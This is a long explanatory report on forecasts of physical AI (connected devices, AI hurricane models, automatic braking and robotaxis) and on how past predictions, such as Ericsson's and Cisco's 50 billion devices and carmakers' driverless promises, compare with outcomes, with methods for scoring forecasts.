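# Forecasts of when AI will connect the physical and digital worlds, and how past AI timeline predictions have fared

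## What does it mean for AI to connect the physical and digital worlds?

AI connects the physical and digital worlds when a computer takes readings from its surroundings, interprets them, and then helps to change something physical. Driverless taxis and robots that unload dishwashers both do this. Since about 2025, companies have marketed this idea as "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, mainly through robots and vehicles. Engineers have an older term, "cyber-physical system". *Cyber-physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as "a system integrating computation with physical processes", in which both parts determine how the whole behaves.

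For decades, people have predicted when such machines would arrive, and many current forecasts fall between 2025 and 2035. A forecaster who writes "robots by 2030" may mean a laboratory prototype or a machine in most homes. Unless the forecaster specifies which, nobody can tell afterwards whether the prediction was right.

### The loop

The course notes *Introduction to Cyber-Physical Systems* describe a system of sensors, software, a network and actuators (the parts that move things), joined by feedback. Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to, is an everyday example.

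Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, and a van has stopped 30 metres ahead. The driver is looking at a phone. Radar and a camera measure the distance and the closing speed, and from these the software builds a model of the scene, with a solid object in the lane two seconds away. It also calculates the car's stopping distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. On a dry road, with brakes that can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, that is about 14 metres. There is still room to stop, so the software only sounds a warning. One second later the van is 15 metres away, the driver has not reacted, and the margin is down to a metre. The software now triggers full braking, and a pump pushes fluid to the brakes. The sensors keep measuring many times a second. If the van pulls away, the closing speed drops and the software releases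 the brakes.

The figures are invented, but they show why engineers cannot treat the software separately from the car. On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, so it would need more than 22 metres to stop. The same decision would then come too late, and the car would hit the van at about 31 km/h.

Real systems also fail earlier in the loop, when predicting what another road user will do. The motoring association AAA tested four 2026 model-year cars at intersections, Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026. Automatic braking prevented collisions in the standardized scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

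### Four levels of connection

Forecasts about "connected" or "intelligent" machines refer to at least four things, which differ in how much the machine does by itself.

The simplest links between the physical and digital worlds are devices that report data, such as a water meter that sends its reading to the utility or a watch that logs a heartbeat. A person or another program decides how to respond. Networks of these devices are usually called the Internet of Things. NIST notes that the Internet of Things overlaps considerably with cyber-physical systems and that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. This is one reason old forecasts are hard to grade.

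The next kind of connection is a model that mirrors a physical system and predicts its behavior. A digital twin is a software copy of a particular object, such as a jet engine. Engineers keep updating the copy with readings from the original and run it forward to predict when a part will wear out. A weather model does much the same for the atmosphere.

Autonomous vehicles and robots that handle objects both complete the whole loop, from sensing to physical action, without a person. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) counts self-driving cars as robots, since it defines a robot as any engineered thing that senses and has physical effects. Forecasters mostly treat the two separately because a car has to avoid objects, while a kitchen robot has to handle them, including ones that bend, spill or break. Developers also have far less data for training robots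 than for training language models. The Stanford review compares the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) behind a large language model with at most a million or so "episodes" in the largest robot datasets, where an episode is the record of one task from start to finish.

Some robots contain no AI. The Stanford review's examples include early robot vacuum cleaners and surgical instruments that a surgeon operates by remote control. The number of robots sold is therefore a poor measure of AI's progress in the physical world.

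### Hurricane forecasting, a link that predicts but does not act

AI has advanced quickly in weather prediction, and hurricanes are an especially hard test. The US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts of a storm's track (where it will go) and intensity (how strong its winds will be). For decades its main tools included physics models, which start from current measurements of the atmosphere and solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on a supercomputer. AI models also start from current conditions, but they use relationships learned from past weather instead of those equations, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

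*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading AI model, from Google DeepMind, works. Google DeepMind trained it on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and only about 10 megabytes of data on nearly 5,000 past storms. The model uses the current state of the atmosphere to compute the state six hours later, then repeats the step from each new result until it has covered 15 days. Random variation inside the network makes each run different, so 1,000 runs give 1,000 possible futures for the same storm. If 300 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast for that town is a 30% chance of such winds.

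For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the best physics-based system for predicting storm tracks, which is run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. This gives forecasters the same accuracy about 30 hours sooner. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates the gain with roughly a decade of ordinary progress.

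The 2026 season tested the model on new storms. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, the model only kept pace, and the best performer was one of the center's older forecasting aids, which blends several models and corrects their biases. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. He is also a coauthor of the DeepMind paper, though measuring the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions leaves little room for opinion.

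Hogsett, by contrast, says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model when checked over many storms. That no longer seems true for storm tracks, since Lowry reports that 2026 was the second season in a row in which DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official forecast at most ranges. Part of the gap is deliberate. Models can change sharply from one run to the next, and the center's forecasters adjust gradually, giving up some accuracy so that officials planning an evacuation don't have to deal with large changes every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, the AI model had much smaller errors, but its forecasts also changed far more between runs.

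DeepMind's model again did better on track than on intensity with Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that conventional models at first predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. The AI model did worse than the center's blended forecast on the storm's strength. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the 2026 evidence comes from the Pacific. Success with one AI model also does not guarantee success with another. The European Centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but Lowry calls its intensity forecasts "absolutely atrocious", worse than a guess from historical averages.

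In this loop, satellites and aircraft do the sensing, the model does the predicting, and people do the acting. Specialists decide which models to believe, officials issue the warnings, and residents board up their windows. This probably helps explain why adoption was so fast. The center could try the new model alongside the old ones during the 2025 season at little risk, and could check every forecast against the actual weather within days. A developer of driverless cars can also run software in the background, but eventually has to let it control the car.

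### Demonstration, deployment and mass use

Every technology has at least three dates. Demonstration is when someone first shows that it works, deployment is when someone first sells it or runs it as a service, and mass use is when a large share of the people who could use it do. A lot of confusion about AI forecasts comes from mistaking one of these dates for another.

For AI weather models, the three dates fall within about four years. The models have existed in some form since around 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The hurricane center began using them in operations in late June 2025, its operations chief says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). By September 2026, Google's latest model was running in Search, Maps and Gemini, according to the company's *Introducing WeatherNext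 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), so almost anyone who looks up the weather on a phone could use it.

Automatic braking has spread much more slowly, even counting only from when carmakers were already selling it. Twenty carmakers pledged to fit it to nearly all their new light vehicles for the US market, and all 20 had done so by the end of August 2023, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024). But IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute that announced this, estimated that only 23% of all registered US vehicles had the feature in 2022. Its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has projected that the share will reach 95% in 2045, according to F&I Magazine's *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* (2018). So a carmaker could truthfully call automatic braking standard in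 2023, when most cars on the road still did not have it.

HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) finds that a new safety feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, took 16 years to reach a quarter of registered vehicles, and HLDI's estimate for reaching 95% is 34 years, according to the trade magazine Work Truck. A safety feature spreads only as fast as people replace their cars, whereas Google can change its weather forecasts for everyone by updating its own computers.

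### How forecasters state a date, and how anyone can check it

Few careful forecasters simply name a year. The most common form of forecast is the median. For one person, a median of 2035 means they think there is a 50% chance that the event will happen by 2035 and a 50% chance that it will happen later or never. For a group, the median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and it can hide large disagreements. For example, answers of 2028, 2035 and 2090 have the same median as 2034, 2035 and 2036.

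Forecasters can show their uncertainty by giving an interval. An 80% interval from 2029 to 2050 normally leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Others give only a lower bound, such as "no earlier than 2032". An arrival in 2030 would refute that forecast, but a late arrival would not, so someone who makes only such forecasts can't be proved wrong for naming a date that turns out to be decades too early.

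A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. Experts canvassed for Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* expected that by 2035 digital and physical systems "will continue to integrate". This carries almost no information, because it is hard to imagine a 2035 in which it turned out false. HLDI (2022), by contrast, estimated that front automatic emergency braking would rise from 18% of registered US vehicles in 2021 to 43% in 2026. A count of registered vehicles can settle that forecast because it specifies a feature, a population, a year and a number.

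Even HLDI's estimate is hard to score, because it comes with no margin. It is unclear, for example, whether 40% would count as correct. Forecasts about driverless cars are harder still to judge. A robotaxi, a ride-hailing car with no driver on board, may still get help from remote staff, so two honest judges could disagree about whether "fully driverless" has arrived. Forecasters who want their predictions to be checked settle such points beforehand.

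### Scoring a forecast

Once an event has resolved, the usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the result. Over many questions, take the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

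Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance that a robotaxi service would open in a certain city by the end of the year, another gave 70%, and the service opened. The first forecaster scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, where lower scores are better. If the service had not opened, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.49. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Alet and colleagues trained the hurricane model on another rule of this kind, which grades a forecast across a range of possible values instead of a yes or no.

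A single event cannot show that the forecaster at 70% is the better one. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, applies only across many forecasts. If someone gives 100 events a 20% chance each, about 20 of them should happen.

Ten events are also too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of ten independent events, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that either none or at least four of them will happen, and either result would look like poor judgment. Calibration alone also doesn't show skill. A person who answers 20% to every question, in a field where a fifth of such events happen, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which events are more likely than others.

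Hurricane forecasters can test whether their probabilities are accurate because they have many storms to check them against. Alet and colleagues grouped cases by the probability their model gave that a storm's winds would strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day, then checked how often the winds did. The forecast probabilities roughly matched the observed frequencies across the whole range. Someone who in 2026 gives a 30% chance that robots will be doing most household chores by 2035 will have only one outcome to check, nine years later. The best available substitute is that person's record on other questions that have already closed, provided those questions were precise enough to grade.

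## What did experts predict about connected devices and daily life?

The most famous forecast about connected devices came in February 2010, when Hans Vestberg, the new chief executive of the Swedish network-equipment company Ericsson, said the world would have 50 billion of them by 2020. Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, published the same forecast in 2011. The broadest counts for 2020 were about 22 billion.

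### Fifty billion devices by 2020

Vestberg made the prediction at a press conference in Barcelona. Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010) noted that the figure included machine-to-machine connections, such as a vending machine that reports when it is running low. In March, Fortune's *Ericsson CEO devices not phones are the future of wireless* (2010) quoted him as saying, "Our vision is that by 2020 we will have 50 billion connected devices". An April press release, Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010), instead referred to 50 billion "connections", a looser target because one phone can have both a mobile and a Wi-Fi connection.

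Ericsson gave some of the reasoning in a white paper, *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices*. By 2020 the company expected 3 billion people with the means to buy round-the-clock information services, 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters. Customers in mature markets would typically own five to ten devices each. Even if all 3 billion people owned ten devices and every vehicle and meter were online, the total would be only 34.5 billion. With five devices each, it would be 19.5 billion, which is close to the actual total. The rest of the 50 billion would have had to come from factories, hospitals, shops and so on, for which the white paper gives no device counts. It does mention 100 billion processors shipped by 2020, each capable of communicating, but doesn't estimate how many would be in use and online.

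Cisco's version has a stranger derivation. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, predicted 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. Evans, who was Cisco's chief futurist, started from an estimate of 500 million connected devices in 2003 and a finding that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. As a formula, that is

devices = 500 million × 2^((year − 2003) / 5.32)

which gives 1.2 billion for 2010 and 4.6 billion for 2020. But Evans's figure for 2010 is 12.5 billion, ten times what the formula produces. He credits the growth to smartphones and tablets and cites Cisco's own data. Starting from 12.5 billion and applying the same doubling time gives 46 billion in 2020, so the famous forecast depends almost entirely on that 2010 count.

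The count may have been too high. The writer Patrick Tucker, quoted in Pew Research Center's *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025* (2014), gave Cisco's figure for 2013 as 13 billion. If both numbers were right, the world had added only half a billion devices in three years, during the smartphone boom. Reaching 50 billion from there would have taken growth of about 21% a year for seven years.

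By 2016, the number of connected devices was clearly falling short of the forecast. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) put the total between 6.4 billion (excluding phones, tablets and computers) and 17.6 billion (including them). Even the larger figure was 30% below what Evans had predicted for 2015. People kept citing 50 billion, which surprised Evans a little. He told the magazine that people are drawn to numbers that are "really hard to fathom".

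Counts of connected devices in 2020 differ mainly in whether they include phones and computers. *State of the IoT 2020* (2020), from the German market-research firm IoT Analytics, gives figures with and without them. Ericsson (2021) counted only Internet of Things devices. Cisco (2020) counted nearly all connected devices, including televisions, but its figures are for 2018 (18.4 billion) and 2023 (a forecast of 29.3 billion), so the 2020 figure below assumes steady growth between the two.

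| Count for 2020 | What it includes | Total | Shortfall from 50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, interpolated | Phones, computers, televisions and connected things | about 22 billion | 56% |
| IoT Analytics | Phones, computers and connected things | 21.7 billion | 57% |
| Ericsson | Connected things only | 12.4 billion | 75% |
| IoT Analytics | Connected things only | 11.7 billion | 77% |

The top two rows are the fair comparison, because both companies' forecasts included phones and computers. On that basis, the forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.3. The counts are also estimates. Ericsson lowered its 2020 figure for things on mobile networks from 1.7 billion to 1.6 billion after operators in China removed inactive connections.

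Later forecasters did not reliably improve with practice. In 2018 IoT Analytics expected 21.5 billion connected things in 2025, excluding phones and computers. Two years later it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, citing rapid growth in China and the popularity of fitness wearables and smart speakers. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports the firm's later estimate for the end of 2025 as 21.1 billion, so the 2018 forecast was almost exactly right and the update was much too high. IoT Analytics now expects connected things to pass 50 billion by 2035. A count that included phones and computers would reach 50 billion sooner, but still years after 2020.

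Ericsson and Cisco both sold the equipment that 50 billion devices would need, so they had a reason to prefer a big number. Still, their forecast about physical objects was far too early, and it concerned the easiest kind of connection. A device only has to be online to be counted, even if it doesn't act on anything or isn't useful.

### Pew's canvassing on 2025

Between November 2013 and January 2014, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether the Internet of Things would "have widespread and beneficial effects" on the public's everyday lives by 2025, as billions of devices were networked. Of the 1,606 respondents, 83% said yes and 17% said no.

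Some of the dissenters doubted that anyone wanted the products. Karl Fogel, a partner at a technology consultancy, thought human attention would remain the scarce resource, and that devices demanding more of it in public would not be worth the trouble. An anonymous co-founder of another consultancy expected networked wearables to remain "a toy for the wealthy" and called a bathroom scale that sends your weight to your phone "handy but hardly life-changing". Bill St. Arnaud, an internet consultant, predicted many niche uses but no "next big thing". Jerry Michalski, who ran a project on the "relationship economy", thought the system was too complex and would keep breaking, and that most exposed devices would be open to attack. Many who answered yes also expected a severe loss of privacy.

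Pew's summary lists what respondents expected to see by 2025, with some examples. None of the items has a threshold for how common it had to become, so the verdicts here are judgments about whether each was in mass use, merely on sale, or absent at the end of 2025.

| Expected by 2025 | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Many people wear devices that track their health and fitness | Mass use, at least in richer countries |
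| People control nearly everything at home remotely, and sensors warn of prowlers and leaks | On sale, and common for doorbells, cameras and heating; "nearly everything" was rare |
| Phone apps report pollution and help people get around | Mass use |
| Sensors make city traffic vastly smoother | Absent; congestion remained ordinary |
| Factories and supply chains track goods more precisely | Mass use among large companies |
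| Fields, forests and oceans give real-time readings | In use, with very patchy coverage |
| Milk cartons or refrigerator shelves report when the milk is low | Refrigerators with cameras on sale; cartons with sensors absent from ordinary shops |
| Cars communicate with one another to avoid collisions | Very rare |

Respondents' successful predictions were mostly about devices that only had to sense and report, often through a phone people already owned. Respondents did worse when they predicted large effects on a whole physical system. For instance, some expected vastly improved productivity at every stage of manufacturing. Factories installed the sensors, but US manufacturing output per hour barely grew over the decade.

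The car prediction was wrong about how computers would prevent crashes. Tucker expected cars to avoid collisions because they would be networked to one another and to their surroundings. Networking only works well once many cars have compatible radios, and in 2023 the US road-safety regulator withdrew a proposal to require the radios. Carmakers meanwhile fitted automatic emergency braking, which uses the car's own radar and cameras and so helps drivers regardless of how many other cars have it.

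Individual respondents were often more specific than Pew's summary, which makes their predictions easier to grade. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, predicted that by 2025 it would be commonplace to talk to devices much as we talk to people, but not to control them by thought. Both predictions hold up well, since by then people could have spoken conversations with chatbots on their phones. Jim Hendler, a computer scientist, expected gadgets like the Fitbit to evolve to monitor blood sugar passively. By 2025 Americans could buy a glucose sensor without a prescription, but its filament went under the skin, and no ordinary smartwatch could measure blood sugar on its own.

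Predictions about glasses did badly. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, predicted that goggles would replace flat screens and that desktop computers would be in museums. Jason Pontin, the editor of *MIT Technology Review*, was more cautious about Google Glass, an early computer in a spectacle frame. He correctly expected the public not to wear it, but he thought it would be an important business tool by 2025. Google stopped selling it in 2023. Pontin also predicted that almost all non-mechanical watches would be smart watches, but cheap quartz watches are still easy to buy.

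Michalski's warning about security came true quickly. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over large numbers of poorly protected cameras and home routers, which attackers used to knock major websites offline. The dissenter who predicted toys for the wealthy was wrong on that point, because basic fitness bands became cheap. But that person's main claim, that connected gadgets would be convenient without changing everyday life much, is still a reasonable description of most smart homes. The 83% can reply that the effects were widespread and, on balance, beneficial, and the question they were asked gives no way to decide who is right.

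### Stanford's AI100 reports

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that publishes an assessment of the field every five years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in 2016 and described what AI might do in a typical North American city by 2030. Its forecasts can only be judged provisionally because 2030 is still four years away.

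The panel expected autonomous transport to be commonplace soon, and to be most people's first experience of AI with a physical body. It also thought that once cars drove better than people, city residents would own fewer of them and live farther from work. By December 2026 driverless taxis carried paying passengers in a number of cities, but most North Americans had never used one, so the service was not yet commonplace. Car ownership had not collapsed either. The panel gave no date for "soon", but ten years is a generous reading.

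The same panel was much more cautious about home robots. It predicted special-purpose machines that would deliver packages or clean offices, and expected technical limits and the high cost of reliable hardware to keep commercial robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. This forecast has held up well so far. The robots in ordinary homes are still overwhelmingly vacuum cleaners and other single-purpose machines, although companies have begun to offer more general ones.

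In 2016, several companies were promising driverless cars within a few years, while home robots had disappointed people for more than a decade. The panel may have extrapolated from the mood in each industry. That would be a simpler explanation for why it was right about robots and wrong about cars than that it understood robots better. If so, its good forecast about robots is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

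AI100's latest report, its third, is *AI Goes Mainstream* (Stanford HAI, November 2026), and it has a different focus. AI100 describes it as covering AI's move from research labs into "schools, workplaces, and public life". The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired the panel. The subtitle refers to scaling, which means making models better by training larger ones on more data with more computing power, and to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images and other content.

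In 2016, AI100 predicted that AI would change cities partly through vehicles and machines. Ten years later, it focused mainly on software that people use through a screen. This fits the idea that forecasters expected too much too soon from physical systems and too little from software. But the 2016 report predicted only that cars would be people's first encounter with physical AI, not with AI in general. That could still come true in places where driverless taxis arrive before useful home robots.

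Widespread use of software has not settled whether it is valuable, either. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the new report's judgment that AI "is not yet paying its way". In 2014, Pew asked respondents to predict spread and benefit together, and the AI100 report shows why separate questions would have been better.

### The canvassing on 2035, and what opt-in surveys can show

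Pew and Elon University have since asked experts about the changes they expected by 2035. More than 300 responded between December 2022 and February 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Of these, 42% said they were equally excited and concerned about the changes, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Most of the others were more concerned than excited.

These percentages describe how respondents felt in early 2023, so no event in 2035 could show that someone was wrong to feel equally excited and concerned. The fall from 83% in the first canvassing to 18% in this one does not measure growing pessimism, because the questions and many of the respondents were different.

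Both exercises were opt-in canvassings, in which the organizers invited many people and published the answers of whoever chose to reply. In 2014 they invited more than 12,000 people, drawn from a list of experts from earlier studies, the mailing lists of internet researchers, and a Pew Research Center mailing list open to interested members of the public. Roughly one in eight answered the question about connected devices. About 84% of respondents were based in North America, and only 8% gave technology development or administration as their main area of interest. Pew warns that the results cannot be generalized to any wider population.

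Differences in who replied could have inflated the result. If 70% of the people invited in 2014 would have said yes, but enthusiasts were twice as likely to reply as skeptics, the share of yes answers among the replies would be (0.7 × 2) / (0.7 × 2 + 0.3), or 82%, almost exactly what Pew found. Nobody knows whether enthusiasts were more likely to reply. If they were, more replies would not have helped, because the same imbalance would produce 82% even with a hundred thousand replies.

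The 83% is the share of respondents who answered yes, not the probability that the prediction would come true. Respondents could only answer yes or no, so if all 1,606 had thought the odds were 60%, all of them could have said yes, and the result would have been 100%. Because respondents gave no probabilities, the canvassing has no Brier score, and there is no way to tell whether they were well calibrated.

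An opt-in canvassing is a good way to collect ideas and arguments from people who know different parts of a subject. Michalski's reasons for expecting insecure devices were more useful than the percentage who agreed with him, and a manufacturer or regulator could have acted on them in 2014. A good argument is useful even if the person who made it isn't representative of other experts, but it is a mistake to treat a collection of such arguments as a poll of the profession.

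Most of the statements in these canvassings would be hard to score even with a perfect sample. Many use words like "widespread" or "better" without giving an amount. Others combine several claims, so a respondent can be right about wearable sensors and wrong about their effect on health in the same sentence. Predictions with numbers can also be hard to score. Doc Searls, a journalist then at Harvard, predicted "countless trillions of things" online by 2025. A single trillion would be 47 times IoT Analytics' figure of 21.1 billion, but that doesn't show Searls was wrong, because he explicitly included objects with no electronics of their own, such as anything with a scannable code that links to a record on the internet, and nobody has counted those.

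## How have forecasts of driverless cars fared?

Driverless cars have a longer record of public forecasts than any other kind of physical AI, and most of the predicted dates have passed. Between 2012 and 2020, carmakers, technology companies and analysts predicted that large numbers of cars would drive themselves by the early 2020s. By the end of October 2026, people in 15 American cities could hail a car with nobody at the wheel, but such cars made only about 1% of the country's ride-hailing trips.

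Many of the forecasts use a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering body. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) summarizes the scale. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in set conditions, such as a traffic jam, but the driver must be ready to take over within about ten seconds. At Level 4 nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the places and weather it was designed for. Level 5 removes those limits, and no company claims to have reached it. Robotaxis are usually classed as Level 4.

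### What companies promised

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints a 2017 chart of 20 predictions by industry executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. Brooks, a roboticist, already thought in 2017 that the industry was overconfident. His standard is also strict, as he does not count a car as fully driverless if remote staff can advise it. The table below lists eight well-known promises and forecasts, with a more lenient verdict on each.

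| Who and when | What they predicted | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Sergey Brin), September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Partly met: selected Phoenix families got rides in 2017 with an employee in the driver's seat; the public got rides without one in October 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Missed: its cars still needed a driver's supervision |
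| IHS Automotive (analysts), January 2014 | Sales of nearly 230,000 self-driving cars a year worldwide | 2025 | Missed: no carmaker was selling the public a car that needed no human driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Never happened: Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft (John Zimmer), September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed by a very wide margin |
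| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | About three years late: its subsidiary Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | about 2022 | Missed: about 1,500 in service in May 2025 |
| Tesla (Elon Musk), April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed: service began in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each |

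Companies came much closer to keeping their promises to start a service than their promises to run a large one. Google and General Motors each started about three years late. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project and still owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had less than a tenth of its promised Jaguars three years after they were due. Musk's figure for Tesla was more than 30,000 times the size of its first fleet, which came five years late and had staff on board.

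Eight famous promises can't show how often the industry was wrong, because people remember the bold predictions. The companies were also raising money and competing for engineers. None of them gave a probability, and some chose their words carefully. Ford, for example, said it "intends" to have its car in service by 2021, which is a plan and not quite a forecast.

Some forecasts were better. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in Austin that estimates ranged from three years to thirty, and that the truth was a bit of both. He expected the cars to appear first in places with easy roads and good weather, and to spread gradually from there. Waymo opened its first public driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix four and a half years later.

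Brooks points out that "self-driving car" used to mean a family car that could take its owner anywhere, and that people now use the term for a taxi service. A taxi company can choose its streets, clean the sensors every night and keep staff on call. Someone who forecast in 2014 that they would own a self-driving car by 2025 was wrong, even if they could hail a driverless taxi.

### Why the dates slipped

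Engineers solved ordinary driving first. That left a very long list of situations, each so rare that a car may drive for months without meeting it. Brooks describes one that he met on his own street in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped on a steep, narrow hill with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift gate, and an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to stand in front of it three times to make it back up. A human driver would have seen that the truck wasn't about to move, and would have turned around.

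Even a car that handles such cases well has to be shown to be safe, and deaths are too rare to settle the matter quickly. US roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a company's cars are exactly as dangerous as that. The chance that they will drive n miles without a death is

e^(−1.2 × n / 100 million)

which falls to 5% when n is about 250 million. So a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a single death before it could say, with 95% confidence, that its cars were less deadly than average. Google's cars had driven about 2 million miles in total by late 2016. Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it covers the distance in 15 months. But the company keeps changing its software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a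 new one.

No federal rule requires this proof before a launch. Companies and regulators look instead at more frequent events, such as minor collisions, which provide enough data sooner but may not track deaths closely. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that this is the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data, and that the count includes any contact, however slight.

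On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. Cruise's software classified the crash as a side impact and followed its rule for those, which was to pull over. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but the engineers who wrote the rule had not foreseen this situation.

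Three weeks later, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's closest American rival. The state accused the company of withholding part of the video, so the suspension concerned Cruise's honesty as well as its technology. General Motors halted the service, then closed it permanently in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

Robotaxi operators also need approval from more than one regulator. In California, one state agency licenses the cars and another licenses the taxi service, and other states have their own rules. In each city, the operator has to map the streets, test the cars, and build depots for charging and cleaning. The World Economic Forum expects the time and money this takes to limit the supply of robotaxis until at least 2030.

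Remote staff let companies launch driverless cars before the software can handle everything. The car stops, sends images to an employee and gets an instruction, such as which way to go around an obstacle, but the employee usually doesn't steer. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed cars needed such help every few miles. The California figures suggest it is much rarer for Waymo, which recorded 161,824 remote-assistance stops there in the third quarter, about 4 per 100 rides or one every 200 miles. That count may leave out requests staff answered while the car was moving, so it is not strictly comparable with the frequency Brooks described.

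According to Brooks, Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for more basic help, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

Remote help can fail when many cars need it at once. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. By comparison, California averaged about 1,760 remote-assistance stops a day in the third quarter. If a third of the dark-signal crossings had prompted a request, San Francisco alone would have exceeded that average.

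Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power outages so that they could be more decisive. That fixes this problem, but a big earthquake could cut off the mobile network as well as the power.

### Where driverless cars stand in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that it operated in 14 cities at the start of September, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported 15 at the end of October. The number depends partly on whether San José is counted separately from the San Francisco Bay Area.

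The answer also depends on whether "open" means open to people on a waiting list or to everyone. Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list in Dallas in February and let anyone ride from 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). San Diego and Tampa went through the same stages in about six weeks, and Waymo opened them to everyone on 14 October. If that speed lasts, Waymo is getting faster with practice at the local work each new city requires.

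Some of these services are tiny. In September, the fleet had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The areas served are growing too. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a single week in October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

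Waymo still overestimates how quickly it will expand. In February 2026, when it was serving six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine, all in the United States.

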